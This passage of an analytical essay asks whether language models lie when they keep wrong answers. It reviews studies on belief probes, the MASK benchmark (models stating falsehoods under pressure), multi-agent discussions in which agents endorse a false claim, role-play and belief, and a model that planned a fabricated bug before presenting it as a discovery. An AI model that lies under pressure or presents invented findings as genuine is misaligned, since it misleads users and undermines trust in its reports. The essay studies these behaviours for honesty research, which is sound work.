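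That signal must also stay meaningful as the text continues. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether stability over time should be a fifth criterion, though they think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation. New evidence should change a belief, but a model's own unsupported answer is not evidence about where Clinton was born. If the reading changes merely because the model has written her name, either the belief has changed for a bad reason or the probe is not measuring a belief. The inverted truth readings in Gemma raise the same problem. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, by Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, proposes a test of consistency as the context grows. It uses multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, so that a model's ability to solve the task doesn't affect the result.

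One could explain any such change by attributing strange enough beliefs to the model. *Do LLMs have beliefs* argues that attributing beliefs is useful only if they are judged against what a rational agent ought to believe. By that standard, a model that switches its answer from Chicago to New York without evidence has at best a poorly functioning belief.

It can also be unclear whose belief a hidden state represents. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, describe prompts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. A model can therefore keep track of claims that it doesn't treat as true, and a probe might detect one of those rather than the model's own belief.

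### Asking the model what it believes

Researchers can avoid hidden states altogether by defining belief through behaviour. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as its consistent answer when it is under no pressure to lie. Their benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, each of which gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as pressure to protect a company's reputation. In separate chats, they ask neutral questions about the same fact. They repeat the question three times and, for yes/no facts, add two indirect questions to check consistency. A language model extracts the claim from each reply, and the benchmark counts a lie whenever

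S ≠ B

where S is the claim under pressure and B is the neutral answer. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across model families, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

MASK does not measure the intention to deceive, relying instead on scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. This approach works reasonably well for a press statement the model writes under pressure, but not for the Clinton example. The model says "Chicago" when asked separately and "New York City" in the biography, so the rule would count a lie even if the model had come to represent New York City as true while writing. B measures stored knowledge, not what the speaker believes when making the statement,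 which is what the definition of lying requires.

Ren and colleagues recognised part of this problem and left out prompts that claim to present new evidence, because these might change a model's belief. But a model's own earlier text might also change its belief. This is most likely in "Doubling Down", one of the benchmark's six kinds of scenario, which tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told.

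The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its statements after removing the pressure, and its reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, but a model whose belief changed under pressure could revert to its earlier belief when the pressure ends. MASK also excludes omissions by design, so it would not classify a biography as dishonest if every statement in it were true.

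### Private and public answers in a discussion

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring belief at the moment of speaking. The researchers had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the agents kept arguing for the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call hidden from the group. This call included the recent discussion, so it could detect changes that a question in a new chat would miss. Another model labelled what each agent said in public.

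Across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer when nobody argued for it, compared with 44.8% when one adversary did and 60.5% when three did. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. The next table groups their public statements by their private answer.

| Private answer | Endorsed the false claim | Rejected it | Hedged, ignored it or changed the subject |
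|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.3% | 61.9% | about 36% |
| False | 34.3% | 7.4% | about 58% |

Agents rarely gave a true answer in private and a false one in public, which is the pattern closest to lying. These averages imply that roughly nine in ten public endorsements of the false answer came from agents that also gave it in private. Almost none of the agents had given that answer before the discussion, so comparing their public answers with their original ones would have counted most of these endorsements as lies. Agents failed to correct the group much more often. Those that still had the true answer left the false claim unchallenged in more than a third of their turns.

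The private answer might only summarise the discussion, because the prompt asked agents to draw on both their knowledge and what they had heard. When Huang and colleagues asked for the agent's own view instead, the share of false answers in the final round fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. Hiding which messages were the agent's own made almost no further difference. The researchers measured only answers to questions and did not examine hidden states.

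An agent's public statement also predicted its later private answer. Among agents that began a round with the true answer and spoke first, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false answer held it after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. This doesn't prove that endorsing the false answer caused the change, because agents that were already unsure may have been more likely to endorse it. But it fits the idea that a model's belief can move towards what it has written.

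### Assertions made in a role

If the biography repeats that Clinton was born in New York City, it seems to assert this, as the third step requires. But an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, and a model can write as a character too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models come to represent a character's false beliefs as true.

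The researchers used 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and false claims that each would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Some models adopted the character from a prompt, while others were fine-tuned on 300 answers in character. A third method, Open Character Training, also trained the model on the character's worldview and self-descriptions. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave more widely.

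A truth probe scored the claims on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The researchers also placed the claims in the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended false claims | Reasoned from them |
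|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The misaligned model's rise in truth score is for claims about historical atrocities, while its behavioural results appear to cover a much broader set. The figure for Open Character Training seems to come from an earlier layer, and a related measure at the later layer is 0.20.

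Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true. Training on answers in character raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs only slightly, and the model readily gave up those claims, which supports this conclusion. But the average score for the false beliefs after training was 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims the character would also accept. It must have been about 0.38 before training, so the probe never scored the false beliefs as clearly false. The scores also predicted only weakly which claims the model would defend.

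A false answer in a role that the user requested is not insincere, because nobody is meant to take it as the model's own view. The user who asked the model to name a politician didn't request a role, so if the model drifts into one, the user can still reasonably take its answer as an assertion. The results also show why a gap between what a model says and what it believes is a poor measure of honesty by itself. Deeper training can narrow the gap by making the model represent more false claims as true, which makes it more sincere without making it more trustworthy.

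### Ability and intention

There is some evidence for the fourth step, that the model could have written something else. Rewording the question made Llama 8B retract far more of its wrong answers, so it could have retracted many of the answers it kept. But this doesn't show that the error signal could have affected the text in a particular reply. A linear probe can detect information that a model has trouble putting into words, and a model can't be blamed for concealing something it has no way to express.

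Even if all four steps hold, the traditional definition also requires an intention to deceive, and nothing in the Clinton example shows one. The bug that Claude Opus 4.6 invented is much closer to a lie, because the model planned the false claim before presenting it as a discovery. For ordinary snowballing, the second step is the weakest part of the argument. Yang and Jia's results suggest that models mostly keep wrong answers that they momentarily represent as true, and "failure to retract" describes those cases without assuming a hidden belief.

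### What developers should train for

If models do believe some of their answers are wrong while they continue them, developers should train them to express their doubts. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty, which made it more open about a fabricated bug. Such training risks teaching a model to express doubt indiscriminately, as Yang and Jia's fine-tuned Llama apparently did to some extent. But briefly saying it is unsure of Clinton's birthplace would do less harm than retracting a correct answer.

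Training a model to disclose doubts does little if it has come to represent the wrong answer as true. Developers then need to make its beliefs at that moment more accurate, and giving it more knowledge may not be enough. In Huang and colleagues' study, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the facts in one dataset before a discussion. After a discussion with three adversaries, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%. Developers could train models on conversations that contain the models' own mistakes and reward correct answers to later questions about the same facts.

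Developers could also require models to retract when the evidence calls for it, whatever the models believe. Some philosophers hold that asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth and for answering challenges to it. On that view, the model owes the user a correction because it made the claim, even if it has no beliefs. Developers can test this without a probe by showing the model a reliable record of Clinton's birthplace and checking whether it corrects both its answer and any part of the biography that depends on it. They also need to check that the model doesn't abandon claims without evidence. When Sturgeon and colleagues told Llama only that many experts disagreed, the version trained on in-character answers failed to defend about 35% of its true claims.
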